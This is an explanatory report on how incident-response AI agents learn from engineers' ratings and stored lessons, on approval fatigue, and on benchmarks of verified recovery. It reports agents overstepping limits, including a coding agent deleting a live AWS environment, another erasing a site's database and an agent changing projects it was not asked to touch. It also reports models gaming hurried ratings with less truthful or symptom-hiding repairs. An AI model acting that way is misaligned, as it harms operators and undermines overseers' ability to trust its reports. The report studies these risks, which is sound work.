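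The most direct remedy is to show judges the outcome before they rate. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots with a language model as the judge. They scored each purchase −1 if the item lacked a feature the shopper needed, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 if the item met the need at a good price. When the judge rated immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training but the average purchase score fell below zero, so shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. When the judge first received some information about how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and the purchase score rose. Full information further narrowed the gap between the two measures.

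Training on immediate ratings also made the models less truthful on a general test that was not about shopping. If incident-response agents behave similarly, hurried ratings from one team could make an agent's reports less honest for other teams.

### Whether seeing the system recover is enough

Engineers have an advantage over most of these judges because they can see whether the service recovers and have telemetry that doesn't come from the agent. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a language model's claims without any outside source, and many who succeeded kept asking questions until the model contradicted itself. That method fails against an agent that is wrong but consistent, whereas an engineer can still check the agent's explanation against a graph of the service's memory use.

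Telemetry should prevent the crudest failure in the booking experiment. If an agent says it restarted a service but the command failed, software can catch the false claim by checking the command's log, without the engineer's help. The subtler behavior would be harder to catch. An agent that talks an engineer out of a repair by saying the alert was expected has made no false claim about its own actions that software could check against a log.

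Wen's judges, however, approved many wrong outputs even though they had the story or could run the program. The programming judges are the closest comparison with on-call engineers, because they saw the program work on the cases they tried. Similarly, anyone who checks a restarted login service during the next two hours will find it working. In both cases the observation is accurate but covers too little. An engineer who sees the service recover has good evidence that the repair did something, but little evidence that it did more than hide the symptom.

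An incident-response agent can also change the evidence itself. Liang's method works partly because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulated outcome that the judge sees. An operations agent with enough permissions can restart a process, raise an alert's threshold or move traffic away from a failing server, any of which can make the graphs look healthy. If the reward depends on those graphs shortly after the action, training may favor whatever makes them look healthy fastest. This can happen without malice or planning by the agent, because a restart that clears an alert in two minutes would collect more approvals than a correct investigation that takes an hour.

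Researchers could create faults with known causes in a test system, including some that return hours after a restart. They could then train one copy of an agent on ratings from engineers given two minutes to judge each fix, train another on ratings from engineers given half an hour, and count how often the faults come back under each. Comparing ratings given when the alert clears with ratings given the next day would show how much of the damage comes from tired judgement and how much from asking for ratings too early.

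## Kiro's triage agent and Azure SRE Agent: learning from stored corrections

The experiments on misleading approval mostly changed a model's weights, but agents at Amazon and Microsoft learn from stored text. An Amazon team described how its agent began treating stray ticket comments as lessons, and Microsoft documents what its agent stores and what happens when someone rates it.

### How Kiro's agent works

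Kiro is Amazon's AI coding tool. One of its teams runs the servers that carry users' requests to language models in several regions. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, wrote in August 2026 that when an alarm goes off, an agent now triages it first, to find out whether the problem is real, what broke and who is affected. In a typical month, the agent completes about 250 investigations unattended, in a median time of 13.6 minutes.

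A program called the dispatcher watches the ticket queues and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. Each session begins with a file of standing rules and an index of 107 playbooks, each covering one kind of situation. The agent opens a playbook only when the ticket matches it, because the team found that putting every runbook into the prompt stops working at about ten runbooks. The agent can also search an archive of hundreds of past investigations. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three different providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

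The agent has broad read access but can change very little, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. Each session gets its own credentials, limited to the agent's declared task, and requests for administrator access return an error. The agent may draft a code change for a person to review, but only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. A bad lesson could therefore cause a wrong diagnosis, but that diagnosis would lead to a wrong repair only if an engineer accepted it.

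When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and inserts it into every later session. When a ticket closes, the system adds a summary of the investigation to the archive, which later sessions search first. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent also drafts a new playbook or an addition to an existing one, which an engineer reviews. The rate-limit playbook gained a step this way on the same night as the incident that prompted it.

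The team has stored hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, so most runs produced none, either because the diagnosis was right or because nobody looked closely enough to find the mistake.

### Ticket comments that became lessons

The program that captured lessons used to accept whatever text was pending when a session ended. In an interrupted session, that text could be a raw ticket comment, which the program copied word for word into the store of corrections. Every session receives that store, so later sessions read the comment as operational guidance.

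Somarouthu doesn't quote any of these comments or say how many diagnoses they affected, but even a harmless remark could do damage. Suppose an engineer had written "restarted it, looks fine now" on the login ticket, accurately recording what they did at 3:05 and not meaning to teach the agent anything. Stored among the corrections, the comment would read as advice that a restart fixes login failures.

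If sessions are more likely to be interrupted when several incidents are open at once, most of the bad lessons would have come from the busiest nights. Somarouthu doesn't say what interrupted the sessions, so this is a guess.

The team made two fixes. Software now checks each lesson against a schema, which defines the required fields, before saving it. A lesson such as "Restarted it, looks fine now" would probably fail if the schema required a symptom, a cause and a recommended action. A nightly job then prunes the store.

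### What a format check would miss

Suppose the engineer does mean to correct the agent and writes at 2:55, "Login failures since Thursday come from extra traffic. Add capacity first." This correction would pass the same check because it names a symptom, a cause and an action, but it is wrong because the service has a memory leak. At 250 investigations a month, it would enter nearly 60 sessions in the following week. Most of those sessions would concern other services, where it would be irrelevant, but any session about the login service would start with the wrong cause.

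Somarouthu doesn't explain what the nightly job checks for, so it's unclear whether it would remove the correction. If the job only removes duplicates and malformed entries, it would keep the correction. It might also keep it if it compares lessons with past investigations, because the archive comes from closed tickets. If the same engineer closed the login ticket with traffic as the cause, the archive would appear to confirm the correction, although both entries came from one hurried judgement.

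The agent's other rules give some protection against a bad lesson. It must test and rule out competing hypotheses before it states a conclusion, and Somarouthu says this rule helped more than any model upgrade. An agent that checked the traffic graph and found it flat could reject the stored explanation. But it might give the correction extra weight because it came from a person. The team has published no test of how often its agent overrules a bad lesson.

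Well-formed text has already misled the agent at least once, when one outdated line in a reference document spread into several tickets before a person noticed. The team then made a habit of correcting any session that goes wrong, asking what misled the agent and fixing that document so it doesn't cause the error again. But someone must first recognize that a diagnosis is wrong, which is hardest when the diagnosis is plausible and the alert has cleared.

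An engineer already reviews every new playbook, and the team could have one review corrections too. There are only hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs, so a daytime reviewer could manage them. The reviewer could ask for a link to the evidence, as the agent must give for every claim it posts, and could limit each correction to the service it concerns.

### What Azure SRE Agent remembers

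Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to its Azure cloud customers and also uses it on its own services. When the product went on general sale in March 2026, Microsoft said it had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents internally, and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and were saving over 20,000 engineering hours a month. Microsoft published these figures in an announcement promoting the product, and didn't explain how it counted the hours or say how many of the mitigated problems came back. If each crash of the leaking login service opened a new incident, a night of restarts would add several mitigated incidents to the total.

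The agent writes much of its own memory. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes files where the agent records useful discoveries during a conversation, such as an undocumented dependency or a failed repair. The agent reads a summary file of about 2,000 characters at the start of every conversation and opens the others when it needs them. Engineers can also upload runbooks, save a fact by typing "#remember" and delete one with "#forget".

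Thirty minutes after each conversation goes quiet, the agent also writes a "session insight" that lists the symptoms, the steps that worked, the root cause and the pitfalls to avoid. When a later problem affects the same resource, the agent looks at insights from that resource first.

In the login example, the agent would write its insight at about 3:35 and list the restart among the steps that worked. When the service crashed again at about five, the agent's most relevant memory would be of a successful restart.

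Memory could also help the agent at five o'clock, because a second crash so soon after the first suggests that the restart didn't remove the cause. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Now Builds Expertise Like Your Best Engineer* (dchelupati, 2026) gives an example in which the agent recognizes a problem from the previous week, confirms that the fault is still in the code and this time fixes it. The example illustrates the product and doesn't describe a real incident. It depends on the earlier record showing that nobody had permanently fixed the problem, which a hurried engineer may not have mentioned.

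The team that builds the agent has had trouble with memory too. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) reports that the first version searched notes from past sessions, but these were of limited use because a limited agent had written them. The search also missed relevant notes that described the same fault in different words. The team replaced it with ordinary text files that the agent browses by name. The team has not yet solved the problems of outdated entries and of sessions that write conflicting notes to the same file. For now, it relies on timestamps and marks old entries as obsolete. The team can also save periodic copies of the memory, which would help restore an earlier state.

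### What a rating changes

Microsoft's memory documentation lists an engineer's rating of one of the agent's responses as a trigger for a session insight, so a rating can make the agent write its lesson sooner than the usual thirty minutes. For example, a thumbs up at 3:05 would prompt an insight only minutes after the restart. The documentation doesn't say whether a thumbs down leads to a different insight.

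Engineers can also rate the insight itself with a thumbs up or down and an optional comment, according to Microsoft's *Review Agent Insights*. The feedback helps improve future insights, and the system analyzes comments for corrections and can flag them for review. Microsoft doesn't say who does the review, or whether a thumbs down removes the insight or stops the agent from using it. An engineer who gives a wrong insight a thumbs down may reasonably assume that this removes it.

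It may last a long time. Microsoft's *Data Privacy and Residency* states that session insights are kept until the customer deletes the agent. Facts that engineers saved themselves are kept until someone uses "#forget". The dashboard shows up to 1,000 insights per agent, newest first, so a busy team's older insights could stay in memory after they no longer appear there. A customer could still add a note contradicting a bad insight, but the agent would then have to choose between them.

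Ratings don't retrain the underlying model. Microsoft says neither it nor Anthropic, which supplies the default model in most regions, uses customers' data to train AI models. Microsoft does use the data to improve and debug the service. It keeps each customer's data separate, so bad lessons from one company shouldn't reach another's agent. Within a company, the whole team shares the agent's memory.

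The agent can use an insight without anyone approving it. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview*, documentation from December 2025, says that the agent benefits from insights "whether you review them or not". It describes review as a way for engineers to find recurring faults and gaps in their runbooks. Those are good reasons to read the insights, but an overloaded team is unlikely to have time, and the agent will still learn from the ones nobody has read.

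Microsoft's builders had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sanchitmehta says that engineers could read only fifty of the ten thousand investigations the agent handled each week. They chose from those with lower scores, which is an efficient way to find obvious failures but would miss any wrong diagnosis with a high score.

The team's main measure of quality, "Intent Met", has a similar weakness because it records the on-call engineer's opinion of whether the investigation addressed the actual root cause. On unfamiliar incidents, it rose from 45% to 75% when the team gave the agent source code, runbooks and notes as files. Access to the code is a good reason to expect better diagnoses, but if some engineers accepted plausible explanations without checking them, part of the gain could come from more convincing reports.

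### When repeated approval leads to autonomy

In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents, and new agents start in that mode. But incident response plans have their own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. Review also doesn't cover actions outside Azure infrastructure, such as sending emails or posting messages, unless the customer adds separate controls. Microsoft's *What is SRE Agent?* describes rules that allow a tool, forbid it or make the agent ask first.

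Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve. This is a sensible way to reduce repeated approval requests. But it also means customers treat approvals as evidence that an action is safe to automate, and a repair that doesn't last gets more approvals than one that does because the problem keeps coming back.

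In the worked example, the billing service's leak returns nine hours after each restart, so its engineers would have about 37 chances in two weeks to approve another restart. If they approved every time, the restart would look ideal for automation. If an engineer fixed the leak on the first night, only one approval would be on record. Automating the restart might still be useful while someone works on the leak, but it would also end the alerts that remind people to fix it.

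Stored lessons matter more once nobody has to approve an action. Microsoft says that the agent considers past incidents, its current findings and the customer's runbooks when it chooses a repair, and that in Autonomous mode it can close incidents, depending on the settings. Such an agent could restart a service because a restart had worked before, close the incident and write an insight saying that the restart had worked again. A hurried approval might have started the pattern, but engineers' fatigue would no longer play a part in it.

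One newer version avoids the problem by keeping no memory. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog describes a preview from November 2026 in which developers can question a read-only agent about a single application. Each session runs in an isolated environment that the system deletes afterwards. This discards good lessons along with bad ones, so the agent has to investigate a recurring fault from scratch.

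### Who checks a lesson, and when

Kiro's team and Microsoft both store several kinds of lesson, with different checks.

| Lesson | Who writes it | Check before the agent uses it | How people might find a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro correction | An engineer | Software checks the format | The nightly job removes it, or an engineer traces a bad diagnosis back to it |
| Kiro playbook | Often the agent | An engineer reviews the draft | Engineers and the nightly job maintain the library |
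| Kiro archive entry | The system, from a closed ticket | None described | An engineer traces a bad diagnosis back to it |
| Azure session insight | The agent | None required | An engineer reads it in the dashboard and opens the original conversation |
| Azure knowledge file | Usually the agent | None required | The agent notices outdated text when it next edits the file, or an engineer reads it |
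| Azure saved fact | An engineer | None required | A colleague searches for it and deletes it |

Kiro's playbooks get the strongest check, because a person reads each draft before the agent relies on it. But that person may still be tired, and anything added on the night of the incident is written before anyone can know whether the fault will return. Most of the other lessons take effect before anyone reviews them, if anyone does.

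Azure SRE Agent links each insight to the original conversation, so an engineer who doubts an insight can see what the agent found and what people told it. At Kiro, engineers start from a bad diagnosis and ask the agent what text misled it. The answer may be unreliable, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but the engineer can check whether the document the agent names contains an error.

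### Measured gains from incident memory

Remembering past incidents can make an agent faster. *The Long Game*, a SIGOPS article by the University of Washington team behind the Self-Defining Operator, describes that agent, which became faster and cheaper over 200 incidents. One part proposes a repair, and another checks that the services are up and runs end-to-end tests. After a successful repair, the checker writes a postmortem and updates a summary of past operations. When the team gave the agent postmortems from an earlier run, its average time to mitigation fell by 38%.

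The earlier run used the same benchmark, so the agent faced faults whose solutions it had already recorded. This is a fair test of whether memory helps with recurring incidents, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones, where a superficially similar postmortem could mislead the agent. Speed also doesn't show whether the repairs were good.

This system doesn't need an engineer's approval to form a lesson, so fatigue can't affect its lessons directly, but it can still learn a bad repair. The team reports that the agent sometimes relaxes a resource limit instead of fixing a memory leak. A service with a higher memory limit would pass a health check for a while, just as a restarted one would, and the postmortem could then recommend the higher limit. The team also warns that a postmortem can become outdated when developers change the code, so the agent looks for a fault that no longer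 exists.

It proposes building up experience by having a second agent introduce faults on purpose. Since that agent knows what it changed, it also knows the correct repair. This would give the operator lessons with reliable answers before it handled a real incident, and would take no time from the people on call. The lessons would cover only the kinds of fault that the second agent created.

### Where learning from experience stalls

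Agents don't always write better instructions than people do. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", written procedures that an agent reads before a task, much like Kiro's playbooks. The study ran about 720,000 trials on nine benchmarks, which covered tasks such as answering questions, following procedures and editing spreadsheets, but not incident response. In one method, an agent revised a short human-written skill using its own successes and failures. The revised version failed to beat the original on five of seven benchmarks.

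Some skills contained a shortcut. In a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, one answer option recurred and was always correct, and the agent's skill included a rule for choosing it. On questions with that option, a small model's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5%, while on the others it fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. An incident-response agent could make a similar mistake if restarts had cleared most of the alerts in its history. A playbook that recommended restarting first would do well on average but badly on incidents that needed a different response.

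Skills could also fail after a change of model. A skill built for the small model cut a stronger model's accuracy on one benchmark from 62.0% to 13.6%, mainly because it made the model put a worksheet where the answer should go. Kiro's team can switch models without changing its playbooks, but this result suggests retesting them after each switch. Kiro's playbooks may be less fragile, since people review them and many build on years of human runbooks.

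Experience couldn't supply missing facts either. On a test of factual knowledge, a skill built from facts in the agent's own training examples raised accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.3%. When the agent could request passages from outside sources, accuracy reached 60.0%. This supports keeping engineers' corrections, even imperfect ones, because an agent that reviews only its own investigations can't learn what engineers know from other sources.

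Jin and colleagues built most of the skills with a small model. When they used a stronger one on two of the benchmarks, one method beat the human-written skill on a procedure-following task, but neither helped with factual questions. Better models may therefore write better playbooks but will still need people for some of the facts.

### Useful evidence in a report with the wrong diagnosis

An engineer can reject an agent's diagnosis and still find its report helpful. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, studied this at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Westermo tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, engineers search logs from several machines to find the cause. The researchers built two systems to do this, a single agent and a group of specialized agents. Six practitioners rated the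 systems' reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

The participants repeatedly said the evidence section was one of the most valuable parts. It pointed them to relevant log entries before they had decided whether to accept the proposed cause, and gave them somewhere to start even when they rejected that cause. They found the agent's explanation of its reasoning less useful and its stated confidence hard to interpret.

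A single rating can't record that a search was useful but the diagnosis was wrong. A thumbs up for useful log entries may lead a system to store the wrong diagnosis as a success, while a thumbs down for the diagnosis may teach the agent to avoid a search that worked well. Separate ratings would let a company keep the search and discard the diagnosis. For the login service, "check memory use since the last release" would remain good advice even if the agent had blamed the wrong release.

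Participants also said that a plausible but incorrect conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. One said that if the agent reports that something looks normal, "you might not even think about looking there". An engineer who then writes a correction in good faith may still leave out the real cause, because the report led them to look elsewhere.

The study has no independent record of what caused the two failures, so its ratings of correctness are opinions. The ratings also varied widely. Practitioners preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the group's report for the other, and most saw no consistent difference between the two designs. The researchers ran each design thirty times on each failure, and the single agent reached the same conclusion more consistently than the group. They point out that an agent can be consistently wrong.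 A memory built from such an agent's reports could hold many matching entries for a cause that nobody had verified.

Experienced participants saw little value in reports on familiar failures, and the group thought less experienced colleagues would benefit more. Those colleagues are probably the least able to recognize a wrong diagnosis. If they use the agent most, they will supply much of its feedback. A team that wants reliable lessons would then need its experienced engineers to review reports that are of little use to them.

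## The AWS Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025 and the limits of approval

The Kiro team's triage agent can change very little in production. Kiro itself, the coding tool, can do much more if its user allows it, and in December 2025 it was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The case concerns permissions and approval rather than training, and neither side of the argument that followed suggests that Kiro had learned its behavior from engineers' feedback. It matters here because most of the agents described so far depend at some point on a person approving what they propose, and the interruption and later experiments help show how much approval can be expected to catch.

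### Two accounts of the interruption

The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report and Amazon's objections. Amazon also published its own reply.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
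| What stopped working | A system used by customers | AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
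| A second event | Another Amazon AI tool played a part in a second outage | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company acknowledges the event but disputes where it happened.

The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive repair and a misconfigured role can let it go ahead. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and it is right that a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whoever ordered it. But deleting a live environment was still not a sensible choice, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its reply that Kiro made that choice.

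If Kiro asks for authorization by default, either someone approved the deletion or someone changed the settings so that Kiro didn't need to ask. Neither account makes clear which happened. Either way, the approval step did not prevent the interruption.

AWS then added safeguards, including staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". That could mean a colleague reviews each change, or only that a colleague reviews who gets access. Reviewing only access would help with misconfigured roles but would not catch a bad command from someone with the correct access.

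A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's retail website. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes an internal briefing note that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting it was written for. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Even on Amazon's account, then, having an engineer between the tool and the website did not prevent the bad advice from being acted on.

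### Inherited permissions

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. This is convenient because nobody has to set up separate access for the tools. But on-call engineers often have broad access, since they can't predict what the next outage will require. With such an engineer's permissions, an agent that only needs to restart the login service could also delete that service's database.

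Small mistakes can then have large effects. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, update a website from a new laptop. Because of a setup mistake on the laptop, the automation misidentified which resources were real and erased the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and later wrote that letting the agent make the changes from start to finish had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

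Narrow credentials like those of the Kiro team's triage agent avoid this problem, even if the engineer is half asleep, but they don't guarantee that the agent will stay within its task. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. An agent with permission to restart services could likewise restart the wrong one, and only someone who knows what the engineer wanted could recognize the mistake.

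### How often people say yes

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

As with doctors' overrides, the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people read, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Judging that requires the approval rate for commands people should reject, which Anthropic measured in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

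The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer in charge of a live service. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, the true figure for on-call engineers would have to be several times higher for approval to be a dependable barrier.

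People rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that decline may be because people who click through quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the group that reaches 50. But the decline also fits the hospital finding that clinicians accept fewer reminders when they receive more per visit. In both cases people gave the easiest response more often, with clinicians dismissing reminders and testers approving commands.

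Many users stop answering prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of active command-line users have written rules that in practice allow almost any command. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many actions that nobody was asked to approve.

### Experience and knowledge of the risks

Anthropic's usage data, as summarized by jc-aiwiki, show that newer users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Supervising this way may be a better use of attention when mistakes are easy to reverse, but an interruption comes too late if the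 agent has already deleted the environment.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people check more. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and their approval habits. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

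Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some of its actions without close review, not significantly fewer than the 67% among other developers. This matters for incident response because a repair is often an action that leaves no code to review, such as deleting an environment.

Salerno and colleagues asked why people approve requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered their questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, and about a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". These are self-reports, and people may well understate their own carelessness.

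### Asking about fewer, riskier actions

One response is to ask for approval only when an action could do real damage. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit a project's own code without asking, because version control makes those edits easy to review. A separate classifier model checks riskier actions and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed, and the user gets involved if the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Cursor has a similar system for its coding agent and says only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

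An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, even though it should leave people more attention for each one. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant.

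The model's selection was about as good as could be hoped, yet the second group blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions, while the group that saw everything blocked 60%. A third group wrote its own rules in advance. Most of these rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and when it did, participants approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan assigned some of the third group separately to even out group sizes, so its comparison with the others is less reliable.

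Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fewer prompts would help an engineer facing the fiftieth one. Some of the actions that overreached were tempting, such as buying travel insurance for $12. A plausible but unnecessary repair may tempt an engineer in the same way.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. An on-call engineer would find "this will delete the Cost Explorer environment, and customers will lose access until it is rebuilt" much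 easier to judge than the command that does it.

### A second reviewer

When given the same dangerous commands as the testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, so the human reviewer would have added less than one percentage point.

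Two hurried people would do much worse. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. In practice the figure could be lower, because a colleague who sees that the first engineer has approved a change may check it less carefully.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Human reviewers usually lack this protection, because they normally read the agent's case for a repair before approving it. Peer review might therefore work better if the second engineer looked at the proposed change and the telemetry before reading the agent's explanation.

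Automated reviewers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Hurried approvals can therefore make a second reviewer less reliable if it takes them into account.

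Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people in an experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Deliberately reviewing one major change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. Anthropic's data provide some evidence of this difference, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans will have been turned down over taste, not safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

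Amazon has published no results from its peer review. A colleague can take half an hour to review a daytime change. At 3 a.m., the second reviewer may also have just woken up, and the service stays down while they read. A team with engineers in distant time zones could send the request to someone who is awake. Teams could also require a second person only for deletions and other changes that are hard to reverse, and let one engineer approve a restart.

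### Why near-universal approval is a poor training label

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. If people approve 97% overall but catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the results look like this:

| | Commands | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Approved | 9,700 | 86 | 0.9% |
| Rejected | 300 | 14 | 4.5% |

The 1% is invented, and the other two rates come from different groups of people, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Before review, a command has a 1% chance of being dangerous. After approval, the chance is 0.9%, so the company has learned almost nothing from the approval. It learns more from a rejection, though about 95% of rejected commands would still be safe.

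Reinforcement learning usually depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the average. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, a 97% approval rate gives an average of 0.97. An approved action scores 0.03 above that and a rejected one 0.97 below, so each rejection affects the model about 32 times as strongly as each approval. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn only from the differences. With eight attempts, engineers would approve all eight about 78% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them.

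The few rejections would therefore strongly influence what the agent learns. They come disproportionately from people who still read the prompts and from the start of a session, so they are not a representative sample of the agent's mistakes. If engineers behave like the testers, almost all of the agent's mistakes late in a bad night would be labeled "approved".

Approvals still carry some information. In the table, people approve 97.1% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. The gap between these rates, J in the worked example, is about 0.11, so in theory training should still improve the agent, but slowly. If people catch only 5% of dangerous commands, as they did after 50 prompts, and still approve 97% of safe ones, J falls to about 0.02. A small tendency to approve confident reports could then outweigh this gap.

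Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a system shouldn't treat it by itself as evidence that the user wants the same decision automated in future. This is a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's advice to automate the repairs that engineers always approve. Engineers may always approve a repair because it is reliable, or because they have stopped reading the requests.

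A company could find out which by using Anthropic's method. During practice drills, it could mix a few plainly wrong repairs into the agent's real proposals and count how many of the wrong ones engineers reject. It could repeat the test late in a shift, and give approvals less weight in training wherever engineers had missed most of the planted mistakes.

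## Training on verified recovery instead of engineers' ratings

The Self-Defining Operator proposal includes introducing faults on purpose to build up an agent's experience. The same method could also replace engineers' approvals in training, because software can check whether the agent found the known cause and whether its repair worked. The agent's reward would then depend on verified recovery, meaning evidence from the system itself that the fault is gone and the service is healthy. Researchers have built several test systems that work this way to compare agents, and some now propose training on them.

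### A live system with known faults

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 90 problems. Each problem starts a working application, such as a hotel-booking site, on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their services. The benchmark sends the application simulated user traffic and introduces one or more faults. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces and run commands that change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then reports when it has finished the repair, without being told whether the diagnosis was right.

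Some older benchmarks create symptoms directly, for example by killing processes or dropping network traffic, so the only way to end the failure is to stop the tool that causes it. SREGym introduces defects that an agent can find and correct, such as a wrong port number or a missing setting. It can also add noise by causing brief, unrelated disturbances that clear by themselves.

A language model judges the diagnosis by comparing it with a description of the real fault. It answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each about where the fault began, what it was and how far its effects reached. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of "yes" answers in the three groups, the score is

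S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3,

and the pass threshold is 7/9. A diagnosis that gets every question in one group wrong scores at most 6/9 and fails. Some questions count against a diagnosis that blames healthy components, so listing every possible cause doesn't help.

On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) agreed with a human expert 95% of the time, or 0.90 after adjusting for chance. Two other models agreed with the expert less closely, at 0.70 and 0.76. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement is good enough for comparing agents, but training requires a more reliable judge because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as models did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

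Ordinary software checks the repair, with a separate check for each problem. Each check tests whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed. If the agent only restarts the leaking login service, the check should fail even after the alert has cleared, because the leak is still in the code.

### Scores on SREGym

SREGym first appeared in May 2026. Clark and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, as well as Stratus, a research agent built for SRE. Each cell in the table gives the figure without noise, followed by the figure with noise.

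| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
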